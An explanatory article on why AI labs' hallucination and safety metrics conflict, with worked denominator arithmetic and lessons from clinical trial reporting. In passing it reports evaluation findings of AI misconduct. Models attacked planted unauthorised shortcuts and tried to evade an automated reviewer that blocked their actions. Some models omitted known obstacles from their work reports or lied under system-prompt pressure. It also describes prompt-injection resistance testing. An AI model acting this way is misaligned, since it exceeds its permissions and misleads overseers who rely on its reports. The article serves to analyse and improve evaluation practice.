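# Why AI Labs' Safety Metrics Conflict, and What Clinical Trial Reporting Standards Suggest

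## System cards, safety metrics and clinical trial reports

AI safety metrics measure how often an AI system does something its developer wants to prevent, such as obeying a malicious instruction or taking an unauthorised action. The best known is the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model states falsehoods as fact. Developers publish these metrics when they release a model, mostly in a document called a system card, and outside testers publish their own. The results often conflict. Two rates with the same name can differ severalfold for the same model, and readers usually can't tell whether the tests simply differed or the developer chose the more flattering one.

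Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. Drug companies test their own products and report the results to doctors who cannot repeat the work. Since the 1990s, journals, regulators and researchers have developed rules on what a trial report must contain and what the trial's sponsor must specify in advance. Some of those rules might apply to AI.

### One model, several measures

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The results table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates on an "Internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post doesn't define the benchmark. It also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, in what OpenAI calls a capability-hallucination evaluation. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is about 2.9, the benchmark and this evaluation may well be the same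 test. If so, the 4.2% is a rate of false claims about what the model can do, and a poor guide to how often it gets history or medicine wrong.

Other tests involve quite different tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which poses factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering and lets the model decline to answer. The three lowest hallucination rates on that version, from October 2026, are 4%, 11% and 14%. None belongs to an OpenAI model, so any OpenAI model on the leaderboard has a rate of 14% or higher. Yet on an earlier version, Artificial Analysis ranked Astra first by net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The search company Vectara runs a third kind of test, which gives a model articles from a non-public collection to summarise and measures whether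 its summaries stick to the facts in them.

OpenAI also tested Astra for false statements in several ways, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports most of these tests. The table shows OpenAI's results alongside the outside result.

| Test | Run by | What the model has to do | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark | OpenAI | Not defined in the launch post | 4.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2%) |
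| Capability claims | OpenAI | Describe its own abilities and tools accurately | About a third of Sol's rate |
| User-flagged conversations | OpenAI | Reply in ChatGPT conversations where users had reported a factual error | Substantially fewer errors than Sol |
| Coding reports | OpenAI | Give a truthful final account of a coding task | About a quarter of Sol's rate |
| Missing search tool | OpenAI | Admit that it could not search | About a tenth of Sol's rate |
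| AA-Omniscience, earlier version | Artificial Analysis | Answer factual questions or decline | Net score of 44, the highest at the time |

All six results favour Astra, and the improvement is probably real. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the French technology site, also reported a significant drop in hallucinations, even though it used independent tests to temper OpenAI's other claims. But Astra is three, four or ten times better than Sol depending on which kind of falsehood the tester counts, so a headline could report any of these figures.

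### What a system card is

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known risks. Some companies use the older term, model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a short document on its intended uses, how its makers had tested it, and how its performance varied between groups of people. They gave two modest examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores comments for toxicity.

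The documents have since grown along with the models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and system cards now have tables of contents like those of books. The word "system" refers to the filters, monitors and instructions around a model as well as the model itself. In practice, system cards mix tests of the model alone with tests that include its safeguards. OpenAI ran many of its tests of Astra with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and ran others with some protections in place.

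The developer writes the system card, chooses the tests and runs most of them, but it may bring in outsiders for some. The security firm Gray Swan, for example, tested how well Astra resists instructions hidden in web pages and files. The developer can also revise the card after publication. In the change log for Astra's card, OpenAI recorded on September 22 that it had corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, is now 64.7 in the card but 63.4 in the launch post. Most contradictions lack the kind of dated explanation that the change log gives for this small one.

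Many people depend on these numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) explains that AI companies use benchmark results to measure their own progress, win customers and sometimes recruit engineers, and that confusion over the figures makes it harder for customers and investors to compare models. OpenAI also uses its safety tests to judge whether a model meets the company's own bar for release. Outside readers also search each card for problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does this for the two models OpenAI released in November, and highlights OpenAI's admission that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Readers of a system card are mostly limited to what the developer chose to measure and publish.

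OpenAI built several of the Astra tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For example, one test uses conversations in which users had already flagged a model's mistake, so a high error rate is expected. Rates from such tests are useful for comparing Astra with Sol, but not for estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong in ordinary use.

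### Benchmarks, graders, harnesses and effort

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Larger benchmarks give more precise scores. If a model hallucinates on 4.2% of 500 items, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 1.8 percentage points either way; with 5,000 items, it shrinks to about 0.6. This calculation assumes that the items are independent draws from the kind of task the tester cares about, which is a generous assumption. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin for its internal hallucination benchmark because the system card does not include the number of test items, as Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out.

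The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response is correct, wrong or safe. Testers generally use a model because there are thousands of responses to check. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe how Vectara's leaderboard uses the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model to detect statements in a summary that the source document does not support. The published rate therefore depends on both the model being tested and the model grading it, and readers cannot tell from the rate which of the two made an error.

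A harness is the software that connects a model to a benchmark and supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. It can greatly affect the score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one, according to Forlini. OpenAI published the higher figure, with a footnote explaining that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and was not designed for this test. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one would badly mislead a buyer whose own software resembles the standard harness.

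Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses to think before it answers. Higher effort costs more, takes longer and usually raises scores on hard problems, but it can also increase bad behaviour. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an unauthorised shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether they would attack it. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases at maximum effort. The launch post reports 48.2% for what appears to be the same test, without specifying the effort setting for that figure. A general note below the results says "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". This is clear for scores where higher is better, but unclear for a rate of misbehaviour. Here, "maximum" cannot mean the highest rate OpenAI observed, because the system card reports 55.4%.

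### How a clinical trial works

Suppose a company runs a randomised trial to show that a new pill lowers blood pressure. It recruits 400 patients and randomly assigns each to take either the pill or an identical-looking placebo. Random assignment should make these two comparison groups alike in age, diet and everything else, apart from random variation, so a large difference in blood pressure at the end is probably due to the pill.

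The company, called the sponsor, pays for the trial and takes responsibility for it. Before the first patient enrols, the investigators write a protocol, a detailed plan of whom they will recruit, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. The protocol names a primary outcome, the one result that serves as the main test of the claim. In a blood pressure trial, it might be the average change in systolic pressure after twelve weeks. The investigators also enter the main points in a registry, a public database with dated records. The largest is the American site ClinicalTrials.gov. A journal may publish a report years later, and that report is what most doctors see.

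Each of these steps leaves room for a sponsor to bias the result. Investigators commonly measure many outcomes in one trial, such as blood pressure at four weeks and at twelve, heart attacks, headaches, and days in hospital. Suppose they test twenty outcomes at the conventional 5% threshold and the pill does nothing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows a "significant" effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Without reporting a single false number, the sponsor can present such a chance finding as the outcome the trial was designed to test, which will look like good science, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, so that the literature contains only the successes.

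Doctors rely on clinical trial reports when they prescribe, and misleading reports harm patients. This is the basic reason medicine built its reporting rules, although it took public scandals to get some of them adopted. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. That September a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered at the outset. Journals already had CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials that first appeared in 1996.

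The comparison with AI has limits. Randomisation solves a problem that benchmarks mostly don't have, since a tester can give two models the same questions, but a researcher cannot give one patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting condition. Benchmarks are also far cheaper and faster to repeat. An outsider with access to a model, the test items and the settings can run a benchmark again for a modest sum, while repeating a drug trial may take years. But a developer that dislikes a result can also rerun the test far more quickly than a sponsor can repeat a trial. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that re-running evaluations under different conditions takes very little time. So the rules worth borrowing are chiefly those that govern what people promise beforehand and disclose afterwards.

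### Two questions about conflicting figures

Some of the contradictions disappear once the reader knows what each tester counted. In its own test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, OpenAI found that Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios. OpenAI's rate is an average over single attempts, whereas Gray Swan's is the estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% each would give about a 3% chance of at least one success, so the unit of counting explains a good part of the gap. Differences between the two sets of attacks could plausibly account for the rest.

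A similar thing happened with a test of whether models respect an automated reviewer that has just blocked one of their actions. OpenAI's launch post gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of 0.29%. In the system card, Sol tried to get round the reviewer in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, and exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup in 0.3%. The launch figure seems to count only the exploits. The arithmetic is correct in both documents, but a customer who read only the launch post would see a rate about seventeen times lower than the system card's 5%.

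The other question is which of medicine's rules would expose or prevent the contradictions that remain after this kind of analysis. One example is the 4.2% hallucination rate, which OpenAI changed to 2% on launch day and then changed back. Without a definition, an item count or a plan fixed in advance, an outsider has no good way to decide between the two figures.

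## What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI did not define its 4.2% figure, and the word "hallucination" does little to clarify it, because researchers and developers use the word for at least five different faults. A model may contradict a document the user supplied. It may state something false about the world, or something that no source available to it supports, which can be a fault even when the statement is true. It may also accept a false premise in the question or cite a publication that doesn't exist.

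The same sentence can be a hallucination in one test and a correct answer in another. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a press release that gives the wrong founding year for a company. A test like Vectara's checks summaries against their sources, so if the model corrects the year without saying so, the test should count a hallucination, even though a fact-checker would find no error. If the model copies the wrong year, the summary passes Vectara's test, but a fact-checker would mark it as wrong.

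Graders can miss invented citations and lucky guesses. A model may cite a nonexistent journal article for a true statement about aspirin, and a grader who checks only the statement will mark it correct. A model that correctly guesses an obscure painter's birthplace also gets full marks on an ordinary quiz, although it had no grounds for the answer.

### Hallucination and factuality

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposes classifying these faults by what the tester compares an answer with. It defines factuality as correctness according to an established outside source, and hallucination as inconsistency with material the model had access to, either in its training data or in the prompt. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or adds something the prompt doesn't support, as when a summary includes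 a detail missing from the article. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the prompt can neither confirm nor refute it.

*HalluLens* illustrates the difference between a hallucination and a factual error with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. If a model's training data ends in 2023, it may well answer today that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. A factuality test would mark that answer wrong, because Paris held the Games in 2024. But the answer isn't a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition, because it agrees with what the model learned.

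The same reasoning applies to popular myths. TruthfulQA is a widely used test whose questions invite models to repeat common misconceptions, and many developers have cited it as a hallucination test. Bang and colleagues argue that it mainly measures factuality, because the models learned those misconceptions from their training data. They also object that two much-cited surveys from 2023 have no category for conflict with the training data. Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, while Zhang and colleagues divide them into conflicts with the input, with the context and with facts.

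Distinguishing hallucinations from outdated answers is useful in practice because they need different fixes. Training a model to decline when it is unsure can reduce hallucinations, but it teaches the model no new facts. A search tool or fresher data can correct outdated answers. A developer who treats the two problems as one may not know which fix to try.

The definition is much harder for independent testers to use. Developers rarely let anyone inspect their training data, so testers usually can't check whether a false answer agrees with it. To work around this, Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and ask about animals and products that don't exist. Training data also contain contradictions. They do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the data contain evidence for it, and data drawn from much of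 the internet probably contain some support for many falsehoods. Under this definition, a chatbot that repeats a common medical myth from its training data may not be hallucinating, even though the patient is still misinformed.

Even this narrow definition doesn't yield a single rate. The authors tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. When GPT-4o attempted their short Wikipedia questions, it was wrong 45% of the time, and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, was wrong 48% of the time. When they asked about things that don't exist, GPT-4o supplied made-up information in 42% of cases and the Llama model in only 13%. Both tests measure extrinsic hallucination. A reader could conclude from one that the models are about equally unreliable, and from the other that GPT-4o is three times worse. (The Llama model also declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions, so its low rate probably owes more to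 caution than to knowledge.)

### Claims, responses and major errors

A tester with a settled definition still has to decide what to count. A chart OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025 shows how much this choice matters. It covers four models answering prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. The chart's title uses the term "factuality" and its axis is labelled "hallucination rate", a mixing of terms that *HalluLens* criticises. The last column below is calculated from the three numbers OpenAI gave for each model, as explained underneath.

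| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The 7.2 correct claims in an average gpt-5-thinking response are 95.5% of the total, so the response contains about 7.5 claims (7.2 ÷ 0.955). If each claim independently has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 71% of responses (0.955^7.5) would contain no errors. The other 29% would contain at least one, which is about six times the published 4.8%.

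Part of the gap probably exists because errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name at the start of a biography will then give the wrong birthplace, employer and awards. If gpt-5-thinking makes 7.5 claims per response and 4.5% of them are incorrect, it makes about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses. If each response with errors had three of them, only about 11 of the 100 responses would contain an error.

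Clustering can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Each faulty response would need about seven wrong claims, nearly everything in it, to fit 34 errors into 4.8 responses. So the restriction to "major" errors must account for much of the difference. If errors came in bunches of three, as in the example, the published figure would mean that a little under half of the faulty responses contained a major error. The chart doesn't show how much of the gap comes from clustering and how much from severity, and a stricter or looser definition of "major" would change the 4.8% even if the model stayed the same.

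The unit also changes how large an improvement looks. The share of incorrect claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main, which answers without lengthy reasoning, the reductions from GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. Both figures in each pair are accurate, but a marketing department would prefer the second because it shows a larger improvement.

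A model can also lower the share of its responses that contain an error by making fewer claims. At a constant 4.5% error rate per claim, and again assuming independence, cutting a response from 7.5 claims to three would lower the chance of any error from 29% to 13%. This may partly explain why gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o, since it made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o. If errors are independent, making fewer claims accounts for roughly a third of the improvement. A model can lower its per-claim rate by doing the opposite and adding safe, obvious statements. If one claim in eight is wrong, adding eight trivially true ones halves the rate from 12.5% to 6.25%.

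The count of correct claims in OpenAI's chart therefore helps readers see whether a model lowered its error rate by giving less informative answers. OpenAI corrects for length more formally in the health tests of its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, where long answers have more chances to earn marks. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Response-level error rates need a correction that favors longer answers, because every additional claim is another chance to be wrong.

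### The two measures for GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI counted differently again. In the user-flagged ChatGPT conversations, it measured whether the new model's response contained any factual error (OpenAI's "response-level hallucination rate") and whether the model repeated the specific error the user had flagged.

Suppose a user complained that an older model named the wrong director for a film. If Astra names the right director but gets the release year wrong, it has hallucinated under the any-error measure but not under the repetition measure. The repetition measure shows whether OpenAI has fixed known mistakes. Answer length also affects it much less, because the grader looks for one particular falsehood. The any-error measure is closer to what a user cares about, but it counts a slightly wrong date the same as a dangerous dose of medicine, and it favours models that give shorter answers.

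Because these conversations are especially prone to errors, OpenAI tells readers not to interpret the results as error rates in everyday use. The warning matters because the GPT-5 chart did use everyday conversations, and its response-level figure counted only major errors. Someone who compared the two response-level rates could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had become less truthful in a year, even though both the conversations and the threshold for an error had changed.

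The comparison with Sol is sounder. Astra did better on both measures, and the gains were especially large at settings where the model answers very quickly with very little reasoning. A customer who already runs Sol at high effort would probably benefit less.

### How Anthropic divides the ground

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports several kinds of falsehood under separate names. The four main ones are factual hallucinations, input hallucinations, false premises and honesty under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes most of the tests in detail. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.)

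Factual hallucinations are errors about the world. For Anthropic, these include wrong dates, made-up citations and confident answers given when the model doesn't know. Anthropic measures them with four sets of factual questions, one covering twelve languages, and gives the model no access to search. The card lists no test devoted to made-up citations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines input hallucinations as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. This is close to what *HalluLens* calls intrinsic hallucination. The June card has two related tests of 500 prompts each. In one, the user asks the model to run code or read a file when the model has no tool to do so, and the model fails if it makes up the output. In the other, the user refers to something missing, such as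 an attachment that never arrived.

Anthropic tests how a model handles false premises by asking about the same fictitious thing in two ways. It asks directly whether the thing exists, and in a separate prompt it assumes the thing exists and asks, for example, how people usually apply it. The model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. Anthropic reasons that a model that denies the thing exists when asked directly, but explains how to use it in the other case, is accepting something it knows to be false. In a second version of the test, Anthropic gives the model a science or mathematics problem along with a wrong answer proposed by the user, sometimes with pressure to agree, and records how often the model still reaches the right answer.

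MASK tests whether a model stays honest under pressure. The tester first finds out what the model believes, then has a user or a system prompt push it to say otherwise. MASK defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, so a model with a mistaken belief passes if it sticks to it. The standard of comparison is therefore the model's belief, rather than the world or a document.

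These tests can give very different numbers for one model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered about 27% of Anthropic's hard factual questions wrongly and failed to consistently reject 20% of false premises. It hallucinated in about 15% of the prompts that called for a missing tool and 6% of those with missing context. On MASK, its failure rate was under 5%.

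A model can also improve on one measure of hallucination and get worse on another. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than its earlier models. On factual questions, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Under pressure, it was less honest than recent Claude models, mostly because it followed system prompts to state falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless. Whether Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than its predecessors therefore depends on the kind of hallucination.

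The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that its categories keep changing. In April the company reported input hallucinations as a percentage of prompts. In June it put those tests in a broader family, "situational hallucinations", which also included pretending to be human, and it moved false premises and pressure to lie under factual hallucinations. In September "input hallucination" was a score that another model assigned while reviewing about 4,100 simulated investigations, and false premises no longer had their own heading in the honesty section. Anthropic cautions that the absolute values of such scores are often hard to interpret and mainly useful for comparing models. The company has since published another card, for Fable and Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists honesty among its subsections. A reader following one measure across these releases has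 to check each time whether the name still refers to the same test.

Companies also disagree about which behaviours count as hallucination. OpenAI tests whether Astra admits that it could not search. This resembles Anthropic's missing-tool test, but OpenAI's card reports it as a test of deception, outside the section on hallucinations. The same behaviour could therefore raise Anthropic's hallucination figures without affecting OpenAI's.

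### One definition or several

There is a reasonable case for making everyone use one definition. Bang and colleagues complain that benchmarks often fail to specify which hallucinations they cover, or use inconsistent categories, which leaves gaps in the research. A buyer comparing two companies has the same problem, with money at stake. A common definition would also make it harder for a developer to test five kinds of falsehood and then call the best-looking result its "hallucination rate".

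Most people probably understand "hallucination" to mean a statement that is false about the world, but that definition misses an invented citation attached to a true statement, and true facts in a summary that are missing from the source. Defining it as a departure from a supplied document works well for summaries but is useless when there is no document. Defining it as a departure from the training data helps a developer diagnose a fault, but outsiders can rarely check it. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts and a student who asks it about history are exposed to different errors, so a single hallucination rate would serve at least one of them badly.

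A combined score wouldn't solve this, because it would hide important changes. An average over Anthropic's September tests might have shown Mythos 5.1 as roughly unchanged, although it had become better at reading its inputs and worse at resisting pressure. Rankings can also differ between tests in the same category. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the factual false-premise test, but Mythos 5 beat it on the version with science and mathematics problems.

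Several measures are therefore better than one, and *HalluLens* supports this up to a point by calling for separate benchmarks for hallucination and factuality. The serious objection is that more measures give a developer more results to choose from. Fixed names would remove some of that freedom. Each name would have to specify what the tester compares the answer with and whether the rate counts claims, responses or only major errors, and keep that meaning from one release to the next. If the 4.2% does measure Astra's claims about its own abilities, OpenAI could have called it a rate of false capability claims.

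## Unanswered questions and the choice of denominator

Testers disagree about how to count replies such as "I don't know", which neither answer the question nor state a falsehood. When calculating a hallucination rate, they may keep these replies in the denominator, drop them, or keep them and drop the correct answers. For one set of answers from one OpenAI model, these methods give rates of 26%, 54% and 33%, respectively.

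### Five measures from one set of answers

Suppose a grader marks each response as correct, wrong, partially correct or abstained, and let C, W, P and A be the number of each. Partially correct answers are right but too vague. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. The model abstains if it replies that it can't be certain without checking a table.

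OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Later models have overtaken both, but these figures suit a worked example because SimpleQA has no partial class, so P is zero.

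| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / (C + W + P + A) | 24% | 22% |
| Overall error rate | W / (C + W + P + A) | 75% | 26% |
| Error rate among attempts | W / (C + W + P) | 75/99 = 76% | 26/48 = 54% |
| Error rate among non-correct responses | W / (W + P + A) | 75/76 = 99% | 26/78 = 33% |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / (C + W + P + A) | −51 | −4 |

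o4-mini scores better on accuracy, but the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores better on the other four measures, by very different margins. o4-mini's overall error rate is almost three times as high, but its error rate among attempted questions is only 1.4 times as high, because gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

Two of these measures are called "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses the term for the overall error rate, and Artificial Analysis uses it for the share of non-correct responses that are errors. Google prefers to count only the questions a model attempts. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes an "attempted accuracy" metric on which GPT-5 scored 64.3%, compared with 55.7% on all questions, because it declined to answer 13% of them.

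### Two current models with the same net score

AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and version 1.1 has 3,000. The model has no search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues explain that, before each question, the tester tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Artificial Analysis then reports accuracy, the share of non-correct responses that are errors, and the net score.

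On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.1 did not answer 31.6% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 70.0% of those, which works out to 22.1% of all questions.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
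|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| Overall error rate | 22.1% | 2.2% |
| Error rate among attempts | 24% at most | 4% at most |
| Error rate among non-correct responses | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Partially correct or abstained | 9.5% | 49.5% |

(The rates among attempts are upper limits because they assume no partially correct answers, and any such answers would enlarge the denominator.)

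Of the 3,000 questions, Fable 5.1 answered about 600 more correctly than Argon but also about 600 more incorrectly, so the two differences cancel in the net score. A novelist looking for period detail to check later would probably prefer Fable 5.1, while a pharmacist with no time to check would be much safer with Argon, which left half of the questions without a full answer but was wrong on only one in 45.

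The previous version of the question set also produced a near-tie. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a net score of 42 for Argon, with 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, and 43 for GPT-6 Astra, with 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate.

### Hard cases

A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates. Its error rate is zero both overall and among non-correct responses, but undefined among attempts because it makes none. Its net score is also zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, since only three scored above zero. They considered the case rare in practice because even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

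The leaderboard later produced something close to it. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed its lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small can't store much information about law or medicine, so it almost certainly reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question. The current net-score leader has 54 points, so a model that never answers would no longer look impressive on that measure.

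A model that never abstains and answers 99 of 100 questions correctly has an error rate of 100% among its non-correct responses, because its one non-correct response is an error. A much weaker model with 10 correct answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a rate of 50%.

The error rate among non-correct responses can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. Its successor correctly answers 15 of the questions the first model abstained on, for a total of 75 correct, 20 wrong and 5 abstentions. The overall error rate stays at 20%, the error rate among attempts falls from 25% to 21%, and the net score rises from 40 to 55. But the error rate among non-correct responses rises from 50% (20/40) to 80% (20/25).

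The choice of denominator affects a ranking that many buyers consult. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. Accuracy gets 10% and "non-hallucination", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, gets 5%. On these weights Fable 5.1 earns about 8.3 index points and Argon about 9.6, although their net scores are equal. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it currently declines. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points. But its wrong answers would be divided by 30.6% of the questions instead of 31.6%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 70.0% to 72.3%, which would subtract 0.11 points. The net loss of 0.01 points is trivial, but a model's score should not fall when it answers more questions correctly.

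The unusual denominator is also easy to misread. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the Google model led the then-new benchmark with a net score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave the model's accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%, and defined the second figure as incorrect answers divided by total answers. By that definition, the two figures would add up to 142%. The 88% is actually a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, which fits the net score of 13.

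The error rate among non-correct responses is a reasonable measure of how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will receive a wrong answer. The overall error rate is better for that purpose, as long as accuracy is reported next to it, because a low error rate with low accuracy means that the model mostly declines to answer.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

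Accuracy gives "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rule is a main reason hallucinations persist, and they expanded the argument for *Nature* in May 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first version.

A newly trained model will have gaps in its knowledge even if its training data contain no errors. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model could learn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified setting that the hallucination rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training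 is supposed to teach it to admit such gaps, but the paper argues that this training falls short.

The first premise is that a test-taker who wants the highest accuracy should never abstain. This is hard to dispute because it follows from arithmetic. An abstention always scores zero, while a guess has at least a small chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero. Someone who guesses a birthday at random, for example, will be right about once in 365 tries. The paper compares two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses, and the guesser scores higher on every test graded this way.

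Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench scores responses from 1 to 10. An unhelpful response gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by bluffing than by admitting uncertainty.

The third premise is that models learn to guess because developers choose training data, architectures and algorithms partly by these scores. The evidence for this is less direct. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four models, using the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

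| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Net score without the check | Net score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised the net score for all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it, even though it removed many errors. But the experiment trained no models, so it shows that the incentive exists but doesn't show how far developers have followed it.

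Recent releases suggest that they don't always follow it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. According to Artificial Analysis, Argon was five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its lower hallucination rate helped lift it 23 points in the Intelligence Index. Argon still fits the argument quite well, because it abstained and did well on a prominent leaderboard that rewarded abstention.

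### Deriving the penalty

Kalai and colleagues conclude that tests should penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty in the question itself. They call this an open rubric. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that thinks its answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points from giving it. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If the tester wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the penalty has to put the break-even point at t:

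t = L / (1 + L), so t + tL = L, so L(1 − t) = t, so L = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, which is the net score. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, and 90% gives 9. A model that is 80% confident should answer when the penalty is 3, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. It should abstain when the penalty is 9, because the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point.

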